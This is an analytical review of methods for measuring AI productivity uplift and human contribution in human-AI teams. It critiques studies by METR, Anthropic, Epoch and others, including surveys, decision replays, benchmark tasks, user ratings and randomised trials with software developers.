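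The 24-hour threshold means Epoch doesn't need to know how long anybody worked. If the estimates are right, no engineer could have produced that much in a day by hand. But the rise is less certain than it looks. Epoch had only 101 contributor-days for the second quarter of 2025, so the 2% represents two days, and the share fell to 0.7% the next quarter. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also inferred working days from commit dates, so a week's work committed in one day could look like one day's work.

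Merged code usefully excludes drafts that people threw away, but it also excludes planning, analysis and any research that did not end in code. METR's validation does not apply to Epoch's judges, because they saw code changes and descriptions instead of transcripts. Merged code also does not show who made which decision, so it is even less useful than a transcript for estimating what the person added.

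### Replaying a decision

A transcript also shows where a person decided what to do next. An evaluator can give a model the same choice and compare its answer with the person's, which tests the person's judgement more directly than measuring the time saved.

Anthropic compared its models' choices with its researchers' using sessions from January to March 2026, in which the researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments, one per session, when the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course before it eventually recovered. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work before each detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which also had the record of how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It judged the choice by Claude Opus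 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to be better than the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Testing a model only at moments when the person went wrong favours the model. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will do better in 70% of the cases where the researcher chose badly, but it can at best match the researcher's good choices. A test restricted to the researcher's mistakes would therefore make the model look clearly better, although the two are equally good.

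Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. It ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This also shows that the judge did not simply prefer whatever a model proposed.

The two results give a rough idea of how much the selection matters, assuming that every decision belongs to one of the two groups and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. If a fifth of researchers' decisions were detours, Mythos Preview would win about 29% of all comparisons (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would win half only if about 68% of decisions were detours. But many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, and Anthropic did not test those.

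Comparing two models with each other is safer than comparing either with the person. Both models faced the same 129 situations, so the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of better judgement. The size of the rise is imprecise, because each percentage has a standard error of more than four points.

Hindsight also makes the judging difficult. The judge knew which direction had eventually worked, but nobody had tried the models' suggestions. A suggestion that resembled the solution probably looked good, while an equally promising idea that led elsewhere may have received less credit. The models also lacked anything the researcher knew but had not typed. On the other hand, they started from a point the researcher had helped to reach, so the test does not show whether they would have got there alone.

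For a fair sample, the evaluator could choose moments before anyone knows how they turned out, drawing at random from all the points where a person gave direction or looked at the work and let it continue. Someone should rewrite the human and AI suggestions in the same style, since a terse message typed to an agent is easy to tell from a model's proposal. Expert judges could then compare them without knowing the source or the outcome. For a smaller random set, the evaluator could carry out both suggestions with the same computing budget and compare the results. The evaluator could also record how much each decision mattered, because a model might make better suggestions for most of the small choices but worse ones for the few that determine whether a project succeeds.

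### Asking the people who did the work

Surveys are cheap and can cover planning, reading and meetings, which transcripts largely miss. But people find it hard to imagine their work without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked three questions, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have had to hire to replace them. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

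To show how speed and value can differ, METR describes an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the academic has done 36 + 120 = 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But if the website hardly matters, the academic has produced only slightly more value. METR had expected such cases to make the gap between speed and value even larger than the survey found.

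The wording of a question can affect the answers almost as much as what the question is meant to measure. METR designed two of the value questions to get roughly matching answers, but the answers still differed noticeably. Anthropic worded its question differently in March 2026, when it asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they could produce with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Limiting the question to those kinds of projects should reduce the effect of low-value extra work, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI.

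METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suggests four possible reasons. The staff knew about earlier findings that people overestimate the benefit of AI, so they may have adjusted their answers to be more accurate, or adjusted them too far. They may also do different kinds of work from the other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR weakly favours the explanation that the staff's answers were more accurate, which would mean that the other groups' answers were too high. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody measured what the same people produced with and without AI.

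There is other evidence of overstatement. Seven respondents answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Who chose to answer could also affect the results, though the direction is unclear. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

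For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, because they may give less biased answers than the employees. It also suggests attaching a real consequence to the question of what AI access is worth. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it, but people might answer more carefully if they had some chance of losing access for a month.

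These questions are all about uplift. To ask about the human contribution, an evaluator would have to reverse them and ask how much of the value the AI would have delivered last month if it had received only the person's opening requests. These answers could also be biased, since people may overstate how much their own work matters.

### Task lengths in the Economic Index

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), a report in Anthropic's Economic Index series on how people use Claude, contains a comparison that seems to show the effect of human steering directly. Anthropic analysed a million conversations from the Claude.ai app, where people often correct Claude over several turns, and a million records from its API, which other programs use to send requests to Claude. Use of the API is mostly automated. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the attempt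 had succeeded, and Anthropic then compared success rates with task lengths.

In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In the app, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. The data are from November 2025, when most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model had a time horizon of about two hours on METR's benchmark. Anthropic's later reports focus on other measures, so these seem to be its most recent figures for task length.

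The difference between 3.5 and 19 hours may reflect users' choice of tasks as well as their help during the conversations. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the figure for user sessions implicitly measures the human and the AI together, because users choose suitable tasks, correct the output and solve some parts themselves. In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, a shorter article on the same data, Anthropic (2026) also suggests that users break complex tasks into steps and help Claude correct course, but adds that they bring tasks they are more confident will work.

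Task selection alone can make a large difference to the success rate. Suppose Claude would complete 40 of 100 five-hour tasks without any steering. If users recognise half of the 60 tasks it would fail and don't give it those, Claude attempts 70 tasks and succeeds on 57% of them. The success rate rises by 17 points without any steering. Recognising which tasks Claude would fail is itself a human contribution, but it will not help a firm that has to get all 100 tasks done.

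Users also select tasks differently in the two sets of data. API customers choose tasks that suit automation, while app users choose tasks that benefit from discussion. Both groups may give a better model harder work, so measured task length could stay the same while the model improves.

The units also differ, since an app record can contain a whole conversation but each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Success in an API record may therefore mean success on one step rather than on a whole project. The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation well beyond the typical app task, which Claude estimated would take a person 3.1 hours.

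By February 2026, the API data had become harder to interpret. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits coding work into smaller calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. A person may be steering the whole session even though each call looks automated.

*Learning curves* also contains a more controlled comparison. The share of conversations that succeeded was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 with further controls for the model, country and type of use. However, users who had poor results may have left before six months, so the difference does not prove that people improve with practice. The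 comparison is also between users, so it does not show what would happen without a user.

Comparing the same kind of output across products reduces selection bias but does not eliminate it. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products and a single human prompt in Claude Code. The requests were similar, but Anthropic did not compare the quality of the articles, so the other 12 rounds could have improved the writing a great deal or hardly at all. An evaluator could find out by randomly assigning the same requests to a single prompt or a full conversation and having readers grade the results without knowing which method produced them.

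### A minimal log

Much of the guesswork comes from reconstructing people's reasons after the event. A firm can avoid some of it by keeping a short log while the work is going on. For each human act, the log needs the reason, the time it took and what would probably have happened without it. In the library example, with invented times, it might look like this:

| Human act | Reason | Human minutes | Expected result without it |
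|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects infinite scroll and asks for numbered pages | Librarians share links to particular pages, which the code does not show | 4 | The agent finishes infinite scroll |
| Reads the agent's new plan and leaves it alone | Sees nothing wrong | 3 | No change |
| Tries the numbered pages and makes ranking the new goal | The first page is full of irrelevant titles | 15 | The site gets numbered pages but still has poor results |
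| Reads the code and commits part of it | Some of it repeats a function the site already has | 25 | The site works, but is harder to maintain |

The second row matters because a log of interventions alone would leave out time spent checking sound work. It would also leave out faults that the person looked at and missed, which would make their judgement look better than it was. If such a fault appears later, someone should add it to the original row.

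The developer should fill in the last column before seeing what the agent does next, to limit hindsight bias. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Software can record the act and its time from the transcript, but the person has to supply the reason, including for silent acts such as discarding a draft. If logging every session takes too long, the firm can pick sessions at random. It should not let people choose which ones to log, because they may remember only their most useful corrections.

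Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. If a person supervises three agents in parallel for an hour, the log should divide that hour among them instead of counting it three times. It should also record how long each agent waited for a reply, because a correction that takes two minutes to type may hold up the work for an hour. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input causes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

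The last column is still a guess, but the firm can test a sample of the entries. It saves a copy of the project before one in ten of the logged acts, chosen at random. The agent continues on the copy without the person's input, using the same computing budget as the original. If the agent asks a question, it gets a fixed reply, such as "use your own judgement". Graders who do not know which version had human help score both. If the versions with the acts average 70 points and those without them average 64, the acts add six points on average.

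The firm cannot multiply six points by the number of acts to get the whole human contribution, because one good correction may make the next unnecessary, or a change of goal may make earlier corrections worthless. To measure the total, the firm also needs runs in which the agent gets only the opening request. These runs don't measure the person's choice of which tasks to hand over, so the log should include tasks that the person considered giving to the agent but kept. Where a mistake would do no harm, the firm can give the agent a random sample of those tasks on a copy of the project and see whether the person was right to keep them.

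## Testing human-AI teams on set tasks with human graders

A test on set tasks measures how the work would have gone without the person, which somebody usually has to guess from a log of real work. The experimenter gives the same tasks to people working with AI and to a comparison group, which may be the AI alone, and qualified people grade the results. But participants work on somebody else's tasks, which limits what the test can measure.

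### Four comparisons

*Cyborg evals* proposes testing "cyborgs", meaning people working with AI, whenever a new model appears. The idea has since grown into four comparisons. Suppose people score 40 points alone. The current model scores 55 alone, 70 with a skilled partner and 58 with an unskilled one. The next model scores 65 alone and 74 with a skilled partner.

| Comparison | Scores | What it measures |
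|---|---|---|
| Person alone and person with AI | 40 and 70 | Uplift: 30 points |
| Person with the current model and person with the next | 70 and 74 | What the new model adds for its users: 4 points |
| AI alone and team | 55 and 70 | Human contribution: 15 points |
| Unskilled partner and skilled partner | 58 and 70 | Value of the partner's skill: 12 points |

Measuring uplift requires a control group that works without AI, which many people now refuse to do or are out of practice at. Timings recorded before people used language models could replace the control group, but current models can do many of those old tasks alone, so the tasks are no longer very useful for studying teams. Comparing the current model with the next one avoids both problems because every participant has AI and the experimenter can write new tasks each time.

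However, comparing team scores across models does not show how much people still contribute. In the example, the new model raises the team score by 4 points but the AI-only score by 10, so the human contribution falls from 15 points to 9. A firm that tested only the human-AI teams would miss this fall. It also could not multiply the gains from several generations of models to get a long-run total, because people stop doing some tasks by hand once a model can do them. AI companies also tend to train new models on valuable tasks that are easy to check, and testers choose the same kinds of tasks, so the measured gain may be larger than the gain in ordinary work.

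*Cyborg evals* suggests plotting the gap between the team's results and those of the AI alone over time, to forecast when people will stop adding anything in a given field. The forecast depends on who takes part. In the example, the unskilled partner adds 3 points to the current model's score and the skilled partner adds 15. One proposal for recruiting unskilled partners is to offer very low pay, but this could also attract less motivated people, making it hard to separate the effects of skill and effort. It would be better to recruit by experience and pay everyone the same.

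### Choosing tasks

A task can't measure the human contribution if the AI always succeeds alone or the team always fails. *Cyborg evals* recommends tasks that resemble paid work and allow a wide range of scores, such as making a program faster or forecasting events, so that the test stays useful as models improve.

For *CentaurEval*, Luo and colleagues took standard programming problems and added vague requirements, diagrams and misleading old code. They kept a problem only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions of it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one of ten.

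Selecting tasks in this way can exaggerate the human contribution and hide the harm people do. Suppose the AI alone passes 60 of 100 tasks. The team passes 55 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40, so it passes 75 and the human contribution is 15 points. An experimenter who kept only the 40 tasks that the AI failed would measure a contribution of 50 points and miss the five tasks that people spoiled. Drawing tasks at random from real work is safer. An experimenter who has to drop the easiest tasks should report how many were dropped and keep a few in the test to check whether people make the results worse.

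### Fixing the interface and the budgets

The interface can change the result even when the model stays the same. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a web application in which a person and an agent share a workspace, and either can edit the work or send a message at any time. They also made a version in which the two had to take turns. Twenty professionals tried both versions for travel planning and another 20 tried both for data analysis, and 70% of each group preferred working without turns.

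In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* (2026), Yijia Shao described a later comparison of two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork, which share a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Members of the public did significantly better with Cowork, which needs no command line and shows a checklist of the agent's progress. A team's score therefore depends on the product as well as the model, so the experimenter should not change the interface partway through.

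The experimenter also has to limit human time, give the AI-only runs the same computing budget as the teams, including the chance to check and retry their own work, and decide in advance how to score unfinished work. In Shao and colleagues' simulated tests, GPT-4o's travel plans scored an average of 0.667 out of 1 with a simulated partner and 0.591 without one. But these averages cover only delivered plans, and the agent delivered a plan in 73.5% of tests with the partner and 87.3% without. Counting missing plans as zero reverses the order, with 0.49 for the team and 0.52 for the agent alone. This problem did not arise in sessions with real people, because participants made sure that every session produced a result.

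### Recruiting people and assigning conditions

In her talk, Shao said that agents such as Codex and Claude Code differed much less than the people using them did. If one model happens to get stronger users than the other, the test may mostly measure the users. Having each person work under every condition reduces this risk.

Luo and colleagues tested 45 people, who each did two tasks with AI and two without. Each problem appeared equally often in both conditions, but with different people, so nobody could reuse an earlier solution. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and spread them over two sessions, a day apart, to limit fatigue. Everyone had at least two years' programming experience and used AI assistants regularly. They all had a short training session, without which a test partly measures how quickly people learn the tool.

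Participants had up to an hour per task. With AI, the number of passes rose from two to seven out of 30 on the hardest tasks, and from 11 to 13 on the easiest. Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps most on hard tasks, but the two gains differ by only three passes, which could easily be chance. The participants were East Asian students and recent graduates with an average age of 21, so experienced engineers might have done quite differently.

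A team score is also hard to divide between the partners. In one recorded session, the agent copied a slow method from the misleading old code. The participant told it to ignore that code and remove matching pairs from a grid until none were left. This was the right idea, but rechecking the whole grid after every move was still too slow, so the agent suggested rechecking only the rows and columns that had changed. The solution drew on both partners' ideas, so it would be arbitrary to say that each contributed half. The experimenter can still measure how much worse the result is without the person.

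Some teams failed because the person stepped in too late. For example, some participants let the agent pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 of their 60 minutes before checking its work. Recording when participants first check the agent's work would help to separate these failures from those caused by a lack of skill.

### What $10,000 buys

Proponents of these tests estimate that testing each new model costs roughly $10,000. That is $200 an hour for the 50 one-hour tasks mentioned earlier, a plausible rate for a skilled engineer. The proponents acknowledge that each task may need two or three engineers, and that specialists could cost ten times as much.

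The estimate covers one attempt at each task with the new model. A fair comparison also needs people using the current model at the same time, because results from last year would reflect different people and habits. Adding those attempts raises the cost to $20,000. If two graders spend 15 minutes on each of the 100 results at the same hourly rate, grading adds another $10,000.

Even then, the test would detect only large differences. With success rates near 60% and 50 independent attempts per model, the difference between the models has a standard error of about ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points, the experimenter would need about 375 attempts per model, which would cost $150,000 before grading. Using the same tasks for both models would somewhat reduce the number of attempts needed, as would measuring time or quality instead of only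 success and failure. Recruiting cheaper participants would lower the cost more. Luo and colleagues spent about $2,280 on 180 attempts, or less than $13 each, by recruiting mostly students.

### One round of feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an expert comments on an agent's work and the agent tries again. It used 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that freelancers had completed on the marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote a list of requirements for each job, graded the agents' work against it and explained the failures. Agents then retried most of the jobs they had failed.

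| Model | Jobs passed at first | Jobs passed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

All three models date from 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The more lasting problem is that the agents got both feedback and a second attempt. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not let agents retry the failed jobs without feedback, so they cannot tell how much the feedback helped. Some of the failures may also have been grading mistakes, which a second grading would correct even if the work had not improved.

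A better design would split the failed jobs at random into two groups. In one, the agent would get only a notice that its work had failed, and in the other it would also get the graders' comments. If 10% of the first group then passed and 23% of the second, the comments would have raised the pass rate by 13 percentage points. But even that difference might overstate the value of an ordinary client's feedback, because the graders' comments identified exactly which requirements the agent had missed.

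Yi and colleagues also give a way to decide when feedback is worth paying for. The job has to be worth more than the extra cost divided by the increase in the success rate. With Claude Sonnet 4, feedback raised the success rate by about 11.5 percentage points. If reviewing and retrying added an average of $10 per job, feedback would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $87.

### Grading the results

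A rubric breaks a judgement of quality into separate requirements. In *UpBench*, experts wrote five to 20 per job and marked each as critical, important, optional or a mistake to avoid. Work passed only if it met every critical and important requirement. Experts were asked to write requirements that a grader could check within a minute or two, and to avoid words such as "professional". This makes grading more consistent, but Yi and colleagues concede that it leaves out taste, polish and communication, which affect whether a real client accepts the work.

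The same gap exists in software. In METR's study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed automatic tests. People also still control what goes into most projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that agents both started and approved fewer than 0.1% of the proposed code changes it examined, which involved five AI coding tools. Besides the rubric score, a test should therefore record whether someone in the project owner's position would accept the result and how much repair it would need first.

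At least two people should grade each result independently, or at least a random sample of the results. Their raw agreement can be misleading if almost everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of results on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of the results, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Luo and colleagues report kappas of 0.91 or higher, but these measure how well two experts agreed when checking the quality of the tasks. A program graded the solutions. Yi and colleagues did not measure agreement between graders.

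Random grading errors make a real difference look smaller. If graders wrongly fail 10% of good results and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones, a true human contribution of 15 points will appear as 12. Bias can shift the measured difference in either direction, so graders should not know which condition produced the work. The experimenter should remove names and chat logs, put all the results in the same format and mix them in random order. Afterwards, the experimenter can ask graders to guess which results came from teams. If they are right much more often than chance, they could probably tell the conditions apart while grading.

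Outside graders may not know what the participant wanted. In *Collaborative Gym*, 99 real users worked with GPT-4o in 150 sessions and compared the results with those of an agent working alone. They preferred the team's result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for surveys of related research. The users knew their own preferences, which matter a great deal when planning a holiday, but they would also have recognised the work they had helped to make and may have favoured it. Asking both the participant and a blinded outsider to grade the result would show how far their judgements differ.

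### Ratings from thousands of users

Expert grading is too slow for tens of thousands of sessions. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) instead used ratings from people doing their own work with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Their method, PULSE, randomly assigns each conversation to one version of the agent and asks the user for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent stops. The study covered 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions, but users rated only about 5% of the sessions.

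To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict ratings from features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded code to the project's repository. They estimated the average rating for each version as

average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

This resembles the correction for simulated users described earlier, except that the weight λ shrinks when the predictions are poor. It works only if the rated sessions are typical of all sessions, so the estimate may be wrong if angry or delighted users are more likely to leave a rating.

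Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average. This is hard to reconcile with the predictions' correlation with real ratings, which was at best 0.29. By the usual formula, that correlation would narrow an interval by only about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the program had already learned from some of the ratings in the comparison, which would make the intervals too narrow. The narrowing affects the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. With real ratings alone, the interval for the newer model's advantage ran from −4% to 12%, which was inconclusive. With the predictions added, it ran from 2% to 8%.

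The best-known result compares two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower overall and preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. One of the four was administrative work, where Claude also led the benchmark. On two others, research and vaguely described problems, Claude led the ratings by only 6 to 8%. Some of these comparisons may have used as few as 35 ratings, so leads of that size could be chance. The benchmarks and ratings disagreed most clearly on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led the benchmark by 19 points and Claude led the ratings by 18%.

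Chen and colleagues describe the ratings and benchmarks as anti-correlated for these two models, reporting a correlation of −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. But the seven pairs of differences they print have a correlation of about +0.3. With only seven pairs, none of these values is clearly different from zero. The data support the weaker claim that a lead on a benchmark did not reliably predict which model users would prefer.

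The version of *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still relies on this comparison, which is of little use for judging current models. A newer benchmark, *RealCLI* (2026), supports the general point. It scored 33 combinations of models and agent software on task results and collaboration, and found that models with similar task success could differ in how they collaborated.

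### Do teams beat their better member?

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their 2024 meta-analysis, which was mostly about older kinds of AI. The 2024 analysis measured differences in standard deviations so that it could combine studies with different scoring systems. Human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the analysis covered 106 experiments, and teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the person but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

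The update covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely new studies, but the results are much the same. Human-AI teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence.

Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. Each experiment compares the team with whichever member scored higher, and the higher score is more likely to have been lucky. If the two members were equally good and each one's score had a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, the higher score would be about 0.11 standard deviations too high on average, so a team exactly as good as its members would appear to do worse. This bias is probably too small to explain a shortfall of 0.35 by itself, and an experimenter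 can avoid it by deciding in advance to compare the team with the AI.

Results also varied widely around the average. Teams did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not be the cause, because those studies may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

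Some newer studies do find that human-AI teams outperform either member working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made inventory decisions with advice from a language model, which itself received advice from a conventional planning program. Their average score was 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 of the best alternative without human-AI teamwork. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining human and AI forecasts about new business ventures did not improve on the best model's forecasts. However, the people and models in that study made their forecasts separately, so they could not correct each other.

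Later studies have not overturned the 2024 result, but they show that it does not always hold, so a firm still needs an AI-only condition in its own test.

### What set tasks leave out

Participants in a set task rarely choose its goal. If an experimenter asked someone to add numbered pages to the library's website, the graders would check for numbered pages. A participant who improved the ranking instead, as the library's developer chose to do, would probably fail. The experimenter could let participants question a client and propose a different goal, but someone would still have to decide whether the new goal was better.

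Most set tasks are also too short for people to build up knowledge of a project or learn when to trust an agent. *CentaurEval* allowed an hour per task, and *UpBench* left out jobs with several stages. *Kolab* (2026) instead recorded the screens of professionals working with agents on long problems. The more the person and the agent worked at the same time, the less satisfied people were with the collaboration. In *Collaborative Gym*'s short tasks, most participants preferred a system that let them work at the same time as the agent. The *Kolab* result is only a correlation, and difficult projects might cause both more simultaneous work and less satisfaction. But it suggests a way of working that suits a short test may become tiring or confusing in a long project.

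Finally, mistakes seldom have consequences for participants, so they may check the result less carefully than they would at work. The experimenter can pay a bonus for work that passes a later inspection, but a bonus cannot reproduce the loss of a client or a fault that appears months later.

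## Running a randomised trial inside live projects

A trial can avoid the weaknesses of set tasks if people do work they have chosen themselves and have to live with the result. The experimenter randomly chooses the tasks on which they may use AI, so any difference between the two groups of tasks comes from either the AI or chance. METR has run two such trials with software developers. The first, in early 2025, produced a surprising result, and the second, which began in August 2025, produced one that METR does not trust. The tools used in both trials are now out of date, but the second trial's problems have since become more common.

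### METR's first trial

Sixteen experienced developers each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, from an open-source project they regularly contributed to. They split anything longer than about two hours into smaller tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI would be allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI but could still use a search engine. They submitted the finished code for the project's usual review and reported how long they had spent, including any time on changes the reviewer requested.

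The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

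Most earlier field experiments had measured output instead of time. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a study by Cui and colleagues of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. The study had about 300 times as many participants as METR's trial, but it measured output by counting pull requests, the packages of code that developers propose for a project. Someone who splits one change into three pull requests seems three times as productive by that measure. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin toss, although developers still had some freedom in how much they built.

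The forecasts also made the estimate more accurate. The AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly larger. Developers had expected them to take an average of 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing the raw averages would have given a slowdown of 34%. To allow for the difference, METR fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time by hand, and ε is the unexplained variation. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Adding the forecasts cannot bias the comparison, because the developers made them before they knew whether they could use AI on the task.

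The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, not of using it. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers did not prompt a model in 16.4% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI in three of the 54 where it was not. If permission affects the time only through use, dividing β by the difference in use (about 78 percentage points) gives a slowdown of roughly 25% from using AI. A manager deciding whether to offer AI needs the 19% figure, because staff who are offered AI will not always use it.

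METR checked 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and knowledge that nobody had written down. It warned readers not to apply the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might already have saved a lot of time.

### Why METR distrusts its second trial

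The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these figures an unreliable signal. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that AI had begun to save time but do not rule out a small slowdown.

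Their main reason is that more developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) reports that, among the developers it surveyed who did take part, 30 to 50% held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

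METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, but it changed the pay and recruited a wider range of developers while the tools were improving, so the trial cannot separate these influences.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This had been a minor problem in the first trial. Developers in that trial failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything showed a similar slowdown of 21%.

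The reported times had also become less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If a developer reports an hour for a task but spent 40 minutes of it writing other code, AI looks slower than it was. Some developers also said that the finished work differed in quality or in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

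METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the benefit of AI, and a reanalysis of the data supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell in advance where AI will help most, the tasks they withheld would probably have raised the average. However, the faults in recorded time and quality could bias the estimate in either direction, and the data don't show how far above the bound the true figure lies.

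Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and large open-ended tasks that were hard to describe. The trial may therefore have overstated the slowdown across all the developers' work, but it is still evidence about the kind of task they submitted.

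### What missing tasks do to the average

Suppose AI would save 20% of the time on half of a firm's tasks and 80% on the other half. The average saving is 50%. If developers withhold 40% of the second kind, then of every 100 tasks, 50 of the first kind and 30 of the second enter the trial, and the measured average is

(50 × 20% + 30 × 80%) / 80 = 42.5%

The 42.5% is correct for the 80 tasks in the trial, but it would be a mistake to apply it to all 100. A larger trial would not fix this, since it would only measure the same figure more precisely.

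Tasks that people abandon after the coin toss are a bigger problem, because they make the two groups different and so make the result wrong even for the tasks in the trial. Suppose AI halves the time for every task, and that half the tasks take two hours by hand and half take eight. The true averages are 2.5 hours with AI and 5 without. If developers give up on half of the eight-hour tasks assigned to be done by hand, the average without AI falls to 4 hours, and the measured saving falls from 50% to 37.5%.

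An experimenter can limit the first problem by having developers list all their upcoming work, including what they would rather not submit. In the first example, the trial covers 80% of the tasks, so the saving across all the work is 0.8 × 42.5% plus 0.2 times the unknown saving on the withheld tasks. If that unknown saving is between zero and 90%, the overall saving is between 34% and 52%. This range is wide, but a firm can use it without guessing why people held tasks back.

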